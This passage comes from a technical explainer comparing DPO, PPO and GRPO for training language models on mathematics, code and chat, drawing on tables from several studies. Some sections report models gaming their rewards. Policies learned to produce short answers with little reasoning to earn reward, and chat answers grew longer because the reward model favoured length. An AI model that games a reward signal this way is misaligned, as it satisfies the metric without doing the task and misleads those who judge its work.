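| Anthropic's dialogues | 47.6 | 48.6 | 44.2 | 45.9 |
| Nectar | 45.8 | 51.2 | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 50.9 | 52.0 | 45.9 | 47.7 |

Most of PPO's lead in reasoning comes from Nectar, a set of answers ranked by GPT-4. On the other four datasets, PPO's lead averages only 0.3 points. Its lead in coding is more consistent and appears on all five datasets. Much of that lead is because DPO made coding worse on three datasets, while PPO improved it slightly on all five.

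The hyperparameter settings may explain part of this pattern. Ivison and colleagues tuned both methods on Anthropic's dialogues and UltraFeedback, then used the chosen settings throughout. On those two datasets, PPO led by about 1 point on reasoning and 1.8 on coding. Its largest leads were on Nectar, which was not used to tune either method.

The researchers also noticed that PPO-trained models were far more likely to write out their reasoning when given a mathematics problem, even without examples of written reasoning. Working step by step may therefore explain part of PPO's advantage, and DPO might also teach this if its chosen answers showed it.

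A smaller test with Llama 3 8B gave a similar overall result. With a reward model the same size as the policy, PPO averaged 64.9 across all the tests and DPO 64.1. The result on reasoning was weaker, with PPO at 57.0 and DPO at 56.2, both below the fine-tuned model's 58.6.

### Other comparisons on mathematics and logic

Few later studies compare DPO with a PPO that has a value model. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* that GRPO has become the default in many projects, often without justification. The survey by Wang and colleagues also lists several mathematics studies that compare GRPO only with supervised fine-tuning or with its own variants.

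Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with iterative DPO and a rule-based reward. In each round the current model wrote several solutions to each problem, and a best and a worst solution formed a pair. RLHFlow's *Online-DPO-R1*, the accompanying model release, gives these scores:

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | AMC | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
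| None | 16.7 | 52.4 | 52.5 | 12.9 | 16.4 | 30.2 |
| PPO | 43.3 | 79.4 | 62.5 | 33.1 | 40.7 | 51.8 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.7 | 76.8 | 62.5 | 30.9 | 37.9 | 47.0 |
| SFT, then iterative DPO | 30.0 | 84.4 | 62.5 | 33.5 | 48.4 | 51.8 |

PPO solved five more of the 30 AIME problems than iterative DPO. Those five problems account for 3.3 points of PPO's 4.8-point lead in the average across the five benchmarks. On the other four benchmarks, PPO averaged 53.9 and iterative DPO 52.0. Iterative DPO matched PPO overall when supervised fine-tuning came first, but the comparison is unequal because the PPO run had no such warm-up.

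Xiong and colleagues started from the same base model. They left out AIME because its results were too noisy. Averaged over MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, PPO reached 52.5% and iterative DPO 48.8%. Nearly three-quarters of PPO's lead came from Minerva Math, where PPO scored 39.3% and DPO 31.2%. On OlympiadBench, DPO was 0.2 points ahead.

The Minerva gap may be due more to software than to the algorithms. Xiong and colleagues ran iterative DPO in a separate codebase from the other methods. In their experiments, rejection sampling, which fine-tunes a model on its own correct solutions, scored 40.8% on Minerva, about the same as PPO. In the earlier release, rejection sampling, PPO and iterative DPO had all scored between 30% and 34%. The two studies also share three authors, so they are not independent replications.

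In a comparison on logic, by contrast, DPO beat PPO. *Learning Planning-based Reasoning by Trajectories Collection and Process Reward Synthesizing* (2024) trained a version of Llama 2 7B with each method, using rewards for intermediate steps as well as final answers. The DPO-based runs finished in under 16 hours on four H100 GPUs, while PPO needed more than 40. DPO may have had an advantage, because the starting model had already been through one round of the same DPO training.

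### Five possible causes of PPO's lead

PPO and DPO differ in more than their losses. PPO also learns from fresh answers, can draw on a stronger grader, can use prompts that have no preference pairs, and often gets more tuning. The main experiments control for these differences to varying degrees:

| Possible cause | Code graded by tests | Shared preference pairs | Mathematics with answer checks |
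|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | differs | differs | differs |
| Fresh answers | PPO throughout, DPO between rounds | PPO only | PPO throughout, DPO between rounds |
| Grader | same tests | reward model fitted to DPO's pairs | same kind of check |
| Prompts | same | same | same or similar |
| Tuning | unequal | both tuned on two datasets | separate codebases |

To measure the effect of grader quality, Ivison and colleagues replaced PPO's 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on the same UltraFeedback pairs. Accuracy on GSM8K was 46% before PPO, 53% after PPO with the smaller reward model, and 58% with the larger one. The larger reward model raised the average across all tests by only 0.6 points, so it helped mainly with mathematics.

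A higher score on a reward-model test did not guarantee a better policy. Training the 13B reward model on a larger mixture that included mathematics raised its score on RewardBench, a standard reward-model test, from 61.0 to 79.8, but GSM8K accuracy after PPO fell from 53% to 51%.

PPO also didn't get the full benefit of the 70B reward model. When that model picked the best of 16 answers from the original policy, accuracy on GSM8K was 67%, nine points higher than the PPO-trained model achieved with single answers. These runs show how much PPO's results depend on the reward model, but not how much DPO would gain if the 70B model relabelled its preference pairs.

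Grader quality can't explain the gap between the methods on code, because both used the same tests. But converting test results into pairs discards some information. When five programs fail, PPO can learn that all five approaches were bad, whereas DPO can't learn from any of the programs until it has a correct one to pair them with.

**Extra prompts.** PPO can train on any prompt that its reward model can grade. Ivison and colleagues used GSM8K's training problems as prompts, without showing the policy the answers, and raised test accuracy from 46% to 62% with a 70B reward model. With the 13B UltraFeedback reward model, prompts from outside UltraFeedback made the results worse, probably because the reward model graded unfamiliar problems badly.

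Training on a broader mixture of chat, mathematics and code prompts did not consistently improve results. With Llama 3 8B and a 70B reward model, it lowered the reasoning score from 60.8 to 40.6. PPO can use extra prompts in a way that offline DPO cannot, but they do not explain PPO's lead in the main comparison, where both methods used the same prompts.

The code experiments weakly suggest that fresh answers help, since iterative DPO solved 3.2% of the CodeContests problems and ordinary DPO solved none. But the two runs also used different programs, and both solved far fewer problems than the fine-tuned model.

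Ivison and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of freshness within PPO. They had the policy write 512 answers at a time instead of 64, but still updated it on 64 at a time, so the later updates used answers from a slightly outdated policy. Training time fell from 60 hours to 12, and the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1. The same basic set-up had scored 62.2 in the main comparison, so the 0.6 drop could be noise.

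**Tuning effort.** Xu and colleagues trained PPO for up to 16 epochs on code and kept the checkpoint that did best on validation problems. They trained DPO for only one epoch because it was already making the model worse. They tried several batch sizes for DPO but kept its learning rate fixed. The choice of β does not explain the gap between the methods. Across three values of β from 0.05 to 0.2, the 13B model averaged 12.0% to 12.6% on APPS with DPO and 14.1% to 15.1% with PPO.

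Ivison and colleagues tried several learning rates and values of β for DPO, and several batch sizes and KL penalties for PPO. Some PPO runs still collapsed when they continued past one epoch. In a longer run with the 70B reward model, GSM8K accuracy peaked after one epoch and then fell, while the win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 kept rising, so developers who tracked only AlpacaEval 2 would have kept training while GSM8K accuracy fell.

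Equal tuning is also hard to define when the methods take such different amounts of time to train. One PPO run on UltraFeedback took three days, plus about ten hours to train the reward model, while a DPO run took nine hours. In the time one complete PPO run takes, a developer could try about nine DPO settings on similar hardware.

None of these designs isolates the effect of the loss. A direct test would build DPO's pairs from the current policy's answers at every step and give both methods the same grader, prompts and tuning budget. Even then, the methods would differ in more than the loss, because PPO uses a value model to score individual tokens, whereas DPO learns from whole answers.

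That advantage may be smaller than it appears. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) examined PPO's value model on school and competition mathematics. The value model predicted final results fairly well overall, which a model can do partly by telling easy problems from hard ones. But when given five possible next steps from the same point in a solution, it picked the best one little more often than chance for most of training. Its errors also grew towards the end of solutions.

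VinePPO replaces PPO's value model with estimates sampled from the policy. It generates nine continuations from each step and uses the share that reach the correct answer as the step's value. If three of nine succeed before a step and six of nine after it, the step's advantage is about +0.33. The rest of PPO is unchanged, so comparing the two methods isolates the effect of the value estimates.

VinePPO was more accurate than standard PPO and DPO-Positive on GSM8K and MATH with both models tested. All the methods started from the same fine-tuned models and used 64 solutions per problem. Each VinePPO update took up to twice as long as a PPO update with the 7B model, but VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time. Accurate credit for individual steps is therefore valuable, but standard PPO provided little of it in these experiments. PPO's lead over DPO in other experiments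 more likely comes from something other than the value model.

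## DPO on freshly sampled answers compared with GRPO and PPO

PPO always trains on answers freshly sampled from the current policy, which may explain part of its lead over DPO on mathematics and code. DPO can use fresh answers too, because its loss needs only a better and a worse answer to the same prompt, regardless of when they were sampled.

### The training loop

DPO on fresh answers repeats these steps:

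1. A copy of the policy, called the sampling model, writes several answers to each prompt in a batch.
2. A grader scores the answers. For mathematics this is usually an answer key and for chat a reward model, though votes and self-grading fit the same loop.
3. The program picks a chosen and a rejected answer for each prompt. It skips prompts whose answers all got the same grade.
4. The optimiser updates the policy with the DPO loss.
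5. Every s updates, the program copies the policy's weights into the sampling model. It may copy them into the reference model as well.

The refresh interval s sets how old the answers can get. In a run of 1,000 updates:

| Training | Refresh interval s | Copies made | Most updates an answer can lag behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | never refreshed | 1, before training | 999 |
| Semi-online | 100 | 10 | 99 |
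| Semi-online | 10 | 100 | 9 |
| Online | 1 | 1,000 | 0 |

Iterative DPO, which lowered every score in Xu and colleagues' APPS experiments, usually refreshes only once per pass through the dataset.

A refresh doesn't change how many answers the run needs, but it requires moving the new weights to the GPUs that generate answers, about 16 GB for a model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each. Waiting for updates to finish can add more time than this transfer. Suppose a batch of answers takes 60 seconds to generate and an update takes 20. With s = 1, the sampling model can't start the next batch until the update is finished, so each update takes 80 seconds including generation. With s = 10, it can generate the second batch while the optimiser works on the first, and the average drops to 62 seconds. Extra generating GPUs can shorten this further, because the ten batches don't depend on one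 another.

### Refresh intervals compared on mathematics

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of the refresh interval in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 261,440 problems whose answers a program can check, filtered from NuminaMath, a large public collection. For DPO, each pair combined a random correct solution with a random incorrect one. GRPO used eight solutions per problem, always sampled from the current policy.

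| Training | Refresh interval | MATH-500 | NuminaMath test set | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Offline DPO | never | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

On the NuminaMath test set, the largest of the three with 1,980 problems, offline DPO gained 2.5 points and the other methods gained 4.9 to 5.7. Refreshing every 100 updates worked about as well as refreshing every update. At 64 prompts per update, 100 updates cover 6,400 prompts, so this is still far more frequent than refreshing once per pass through the dataset.

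Online DPO's 0.8-point lead over GRPO could easily reverse in a second training run with the same settings. The researchers estimated the uncertainty by sampling 50 solutions to each problem, which captures randomness in the answers but not in the training.

Lanchantin and colleagues also kept the reference model fixed in the offline runs, but updated it along with the sampling model in the semi-online and online DPO runs. The mathematics results therefore don't show how much of the gain came from fresh answers and how much from updating the reference model.

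### The same comparison on chat

The chat experiments help separate the two, because the reference model stayed fixed in every DPO run. Lanchantin and colleagues trained for up to 1,500 updates on 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. An 8-billion-parameter reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the answers, and DPO paired the best with the worst.

| Training | Refresh interval | AlpacaEval 2 (judge: GPT-4) | Arena-Hard (judge: GPT-4o) |
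|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | never | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO fell far behind again, so fresh answers help even when the reference model stays fixed. Online DPO beat GRPO by 7.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 but trailed it by 3.9 on Arena-Hard, so neither loss is clearly better. The measured gain also depends heavily on the judge. With GPT-4o as the AlpacaEval 2 judge, online DPO raised the win rate from 32.0% to 62.8%, a little over half the gain measured with the older GPT-4 judge.

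The chat runs tolerated less delay than the mathematics runs. An interval of 100 updates was too unstable to use with these settings. With only 1,000 prompts and 32 per update, the policy would have seen every prompt about three times between refreshes.

### What went wrong in the online runs

In the online DPO runs on mathematics, answers became extremely short and the reward on held-out problems fell when the researchers kept the reference model fixed, although a fixed reference model is meant to make training safer. Early in training, the model's shorter answers were more often correct than its longer ones, so the chosen answers tended to be short and the policy could learn to write short answers instead of learning mathematics. When the reference model was updated along with the policy, answers gradually grew longer. Xu and colleagues had also found that a slowly updated reference model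 helped PPO on code.

On chat tasks, by contrast, the answers grew longer because the reward model gave long answers higher scores. To account for this, Lanchantin and colleagues divided the reward by answer length when they chose checkpoints.

The spread of the policy's next-token choices also shrank sharply on mathematics under both GRPO and DPO. It did not shrink under offline DPO, but the researchers measured it on the training answers, which in offline runs come from the original model, so they would have missed any narrowing of the trained policy. They also tried adding an entropy bonus to the loss at four different strengths, but this did not reliably stop the spread from shrinking.

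DPO runs also diverged suddenly and often. The most useful remedy was to increase ε, a small constant in the Adam optimiser. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size plus ε. If a weight's gradient is steady at 10⁻⁶, the weight gets 99% of a full step when ε is 10⁻⁸, but only 1% when ε is 10⁻⁴. The larger value, which the mathematics runs used, stops tiny, noisy gradients from moving the weights as much as large ones.

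Adding a likelihood term to the DPO loss made no difference, probably because the chosen solutions weren't losing much probability without it. Pairing every correct solution with every incorrect one (15 pairs for three correct and five incorrect solutions) did no better than using one random pair. Adding the GRPO loss to the DPO loss made no difference either.

### Where the two updates coincide

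The similar results are less surprising once the two updates are written out. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, show that GRPO, like DPO, works by contrasting good answers with bad ones. Suppose a share p of the answers in a group are right. Leaving aside clipping, the KL term and the averaging over tokens, GRPO moves the policy's weights along

√(p(1 − p)) · (average gradient of the right answers − average gradient of the wrong ones)

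where each gradient is that of the answer's log-probability. DPO moves them along

β · σ(r̂(rejected) − r̂(chosen)) · (gradient of the chosen answer − gradient of the rejected one)

With two answers, one right and one wrong, p and GRPO's factor are both 0.5. Immediately after a refresh of the reference model, both of DPO's implicit rewards are zero, so its σ factor is also 0.5. The two updates then differ only by the constant β, and Adam largely cancels constant factors unless the gradients are small compared with ε. The online DPO runs on mathematics refreshed the reference model at every update, so they were very close to GRPO with groups of two.

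The updates separate when a group has more than two answers. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* points out that with right-or-wrong rewards, the group's standard deviation is itself the size of GRPO's update. Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, has an update proportional to its square. For groups of eight:

| Right answers out of 8 | GRPO | Without dividing by the standard deviation | DPO on one pair, reference model just refreshed |
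|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.5β |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.5β |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.5β |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | no pair |

DPO gives every mixed group the same weight, while GRPO gives the most weight to problems that the policy solves about half the time. Lanchantin and colleagues also left out dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so their GRPO runs put relatively little weight on very hard and very easy problems.

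DPO and GRPO also differ when the reference model is older than the current policy. Once DPO's margin on a pair reaches 3, its σ factor has fallen to about 0.05, so the pair has little further effect on training. In GRPO, a problem that the policy still gets wrong half the time keeps its full weight, however much the policy has already changed.

*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves a general version of the relationship, in which unclipped GRPO and DPO use the same differences between right and wrong answers and vary only in the positive weights they give them. Because those weights differ, the two methods could still change a network parameter in opposite directions. Suppose one pair of answers pushes a parameter up by 1 and another pushes it down by 1. A method that weights the pairs 0.5 and 0.1 raises the parameter by 0.4, while a method that weights them 0.1 and 0.5 lowers it by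 0.4.

Clipping also changes what GRPO optimises. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) notes that GRPO scores an answer by the average of its clipped token ratios rather than by its likelihood, so a higher GRPO objective doesn't guarantee that right answers become likelier than wrong ones. DPO's loss uses the likelihood of the whole answer, but it doesn't guarantee this ordering either, because it measures how much that likelihood has changed relative to the reference model.

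Lanchantin and colleagues avoided clipping by always sampling GRPO's answers from the current policy. They did not test GRPO on answers from earlier versions of the policy, because they considered the theory for that case unclear. In *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, Yao et al. have since proposed an explanation of how group-based training can learn from older answers. They recommend limiting each update and choosing which data to train on.

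### Are two answers enough?

If GRPO works by contrast, large groups may be unnecessary. Wu and colleagues tested this by comparing groups of two with groups of 16. Both versions trained for ten epochs on batches of 512 answers, which meant 256 problems per batch for the small groups and 32 for the large ones. These are some of the results after training on MATH:

| Model | Answers per problem | Training time | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
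|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | untrained | – | 47.2% | 5.0% |
| | 2 | 2.4 hours | 75.2% | 12.8% |
| | 16 | 9.3 hours | 75.9% | 13.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | untrained | – | 65.1% | 22.4% |
| | 2 | 7.1 hours | 74.4% | 24.9% |
| | 16 | 38.4 hours | 76.0% | 27.0% |

Across all models and benchmarks, groups of two reached 98.1% of the accuracy of groups of 16, using an eighth of the answers and about a fifth of the training time. The learning rate was also eight times higher for the small groups, to make up for fewer updates.

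Hard problems are the obvious weak point of training with pairs. If the policy solves a problem 10% of the time, a pair contains both a right and a wrong answer only 18% of the time, while a group of 16 contains both 81% of the time. Wu and colleagues prove that small groups are at least as likely as large ones to find a correct answer when the total number of answers is equal and the policy doesn't get worse, but in their main experiments the large groups had more answers in total. If the policy solves a problem once in 100 attempts, it has an 18% chance of finding a correct answer in the 20 attempts that ten epochs of pairs provide, and an 80% chance in the 160 that ten epochs of groups of 16 provide. Pairs did fall behind in one result of this kind, where the 1.5B DeepSeek model solved 46.8% of the AIME problems at least once in 32 attempts after training with pairs, and 56.4% after training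 with groups of 16.

In other experiments, larger groups helped up to a point. In Lanchantin and colleagues' GRPO runs, accuracy on MATH-500 was 55.7% with four answers per problem, 58.1% with eight and 57.6% with 12. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (Lian, 2025) found that groups of four clearly beat groups of two, and that eight added little. Wu and colleagues made up for smaller groups by adding problems to each batch, which may explain why smaller groups hurt so little in their experiments.

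### From GRPO to PPO

GRPO is a relative of PPO and can be very close to it in practice, which might suggest that online DPO also matches PPO. PPO has a setting, λ, that controls how much a token's advantage depends on the value model's later predictions. Many reasoning projects set λ to 1 and don't discount later rewards. The advantage is then the final reward minus the value model's prediction at that token. If the answer is right and the prediction was 0.6, the advantage is 0.4. GRPO gets the same 0.4, before dividing by the standard deviation, if 60% of the group's answers are right. The main remaining difference is that PPO gets the 0.6 from a value model, while GRPO gets it from the share of the group's answers that are right.

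Lian trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with PPO, GRPO and DAPO on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. DAPO here is a variant of GRPO, released along with the problem collection of the same name. It drops the KL penalty, weights every token equally and lets probabilities rise further before clipping. The trained models then took four general tests:

| Test | Before training | After PPO | After GRPO | After DAPO, without resampling |
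|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48.4% | 50.3% | 50.8% | 53.3% |
| MATH | 23.3% | 25.1% | 24.7% | 25.4% |
| Big-Bench Hard | 35.3% | 36.8% | 36.9% | 36.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.8% | 27.1% | 28.2% | 30.0% |

PPO and GRPO are within about a point of each other everywhere. The standard error on GSM8K, which has 1,319 test problems, is about 1.4 points. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) also compares the two methods on Countdown, using Qwen2.5-3B. After 250 steps, the reward was 0.5665 with PPO and 0.5747 with GRPO. Accuracy makes up 90% of that reward and correct formatting makes up 10%, so if both models always formatted their answers correctly, the PPO model solved 51.8% of the puzzles and the GRPO model 52.7%.

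Results on other logic puzzles differ. In *Logic-RL* (2025), PPO was well ahead of GRPO in accuracy and reward, and GRPO was the weakest of the three algorithms tested. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes Open-Reasoner-Zero, a project that chose PPO over GRPO and found PPO stable. However, the survey also lists several other projects that did well with GRPO or modified versions of it.

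Different training settings could explain some of the disagreement. In Lian's GRPO runs, KL coefficients of 0.0075 and 0.01 gave the best accuracy, while 0.04, the value used in DeepSeekMath, made the model much worse. With very small coefficients, the model learned to earn the reward with short answers that contained little or no reasoning. The result of a comparison that tries only one KL coefficient for GRPO may therefore depend more on that coefficient than on the algorithm.

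GRPO results are at best a rough guide to PPO. Online DPO tied with GRPO using a Llama model on competition-style mathematics, and PPO tied with GRPO using small Qwen models on one arithmetic puzzle. Xiong and colleagues found that iterative DPO did worse than PPO on mathematics, although the two ties with GRPO would together predict that DPO on fresh answers matches PPO. They sampled new answers only between rounds, so fully online DPO might still match PPO.

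### Pipelines that use both

Developers don't have to choose between DPO and reinforcement learning. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the training stages of several openly documented models:

| Model | Stages after pretraining |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning |
| OLMo 3 7B Think and Instruct | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning |
| OLMo 3 7B RL-Zero | reinforcement learning only |
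| Apertus 1.5 8B | SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO, a final alignment stage |

OLMo 3 runs DPO offline, then uses freshly sampled answers for reinforcement learning. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the 7B reasoning model was trained with DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs, then with a version of GRPO on about 105,000 prompts. DPO used a frozen reference model, which the GRPO stage dropped along with any KL penalty, and automatic checks supplied the GRPO rewards. *WildTrace* repeated the last two stages for the 7B Instruct model, with one epoch of DPO followed by 450 steps of GRPO with eight answers per prompt.

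Running offline DPO first could make GRPO more efficient. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, only 15% of groups of eight answers contain a correct one. If DPO raises the rate to 10%, 57% of groups do, so far more groups provide a useful training signal. DPO raised the OLMo 3 non-reasoning models' MATH scores by 12 to 15 points before any reinforcement learning.

*Olmo 3* reports that adding instructions and worked reasoning to the last part of pretraining raised the base model's average mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7. Even the RL-Zero models, which skip SFT and DPO, therefore start from a base model trained on such material.

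A post-training recipe that suits one base model may not suit another. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reused OLMo 3's post-training data for a model with a different architecture. After SFT and DPO, the new model kept its advantage on knowledge tests but remained behind OLMo 3 on AIME and Omega, two tests of extended reasoning. The developers expect that adapting the data would help. They also found that early results were sensitive to the software used for generation.

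Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments with two kinds of training data suggest that the order of stages matters. They used online DPO throughout, and graded mathematics with an answer key and chat with a reward model. GPT-4o judged the answers on both chat benchmarks.

| Training data | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
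| Chat only | 35.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both mixed together | 57.3 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Chat training after mathematics pushed mathematics scores below where they had started, while mathematics training after chat kept the chat gains and added to them. The order may not be the only cause, because the final chat stage used a β of 0.01 and a fixed reference model, whereas the final mathematics stage used a β of 0.1 and a moving one. These settings may have left the policy freer to drift during chat training. Mixing the two kinds of data avoided most of the loss. The result is a reason to check reasoning scores after a late preference stage such as the one in Apertus.

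### Solver-checked reasoning without fresh answers

DPO can also help with logic when another model wrote the answers. In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models to reason with Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic statements can all be true together. To test whether a conclusion follows from its premises, the model can give Z3 the premises and the negation of the conclusion. If they can't all be true, the conclusion follows. The model can call Z3 several times and correct its statements before it answers.

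The preference pairs came from DeepSeek-v4 Flash, which made at least three attempts at each training problem. An attempt could be a chosen answer only if its final answer matched the key and Z3 had run a meaningful program based on the problem. The rejected answers were failed attempts and some correct ones with weak support from Z3. Ganguly and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the good attempts, then used the fine-tuned model as DPO's frozen reference.

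They tested each model four times on 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks:

| Model | Training | Average accuracy | Right in all four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | None | 85.6% | 64.1% |
| | SFT | 96.0% | 89.2% |
| | SFT, then DPO | 97.0% | 91.7% |
| 9B | None | 94.8% | 85.8% |
| | SFT | 97.2% | 92.3% |
| | SFT, then DPO | 97.7% | 93.4% |
| 27B | None | 99.1% | 97.7% |
| | SFT | 98.9% | 97.1% |
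| | SFT, then DPO | 99.5% | 98.6% |

With the two smaller models, SFT produced most of the improvement. DPO added a little at every size and made the reasoning shorter. The 4B model's average number of calls to Z3 fell from 4.1 before training to 2.8 after SFT and 2.5 after DPO.

Some of DPO's gain could come from the extra training alone. To check, Ganguly and colleagues gave another copy of the 4B model more SFT instead of DPO, using the same amount of computation. On five hard benchmarks, average accuracy was 60.3% with DPO and 59.1% with extra SFT, up from 58.5% after the original SFT. The share of problems solved in all four attempts was nearly the same, at 43.9% with DPO and 44.0% with extra SFT.

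Z3 checks only the statements the model gives it. If the model mistranslates a premise, Z3 can return a valid result for the wrong problem, so the training data also needed an answer key. No experiment used PPO, GRPO, or pairs sampled from the model being trained. Such runs would be practical to add, because the program that sorted DeepSeek's attempts could also grade the trained model's attempts.
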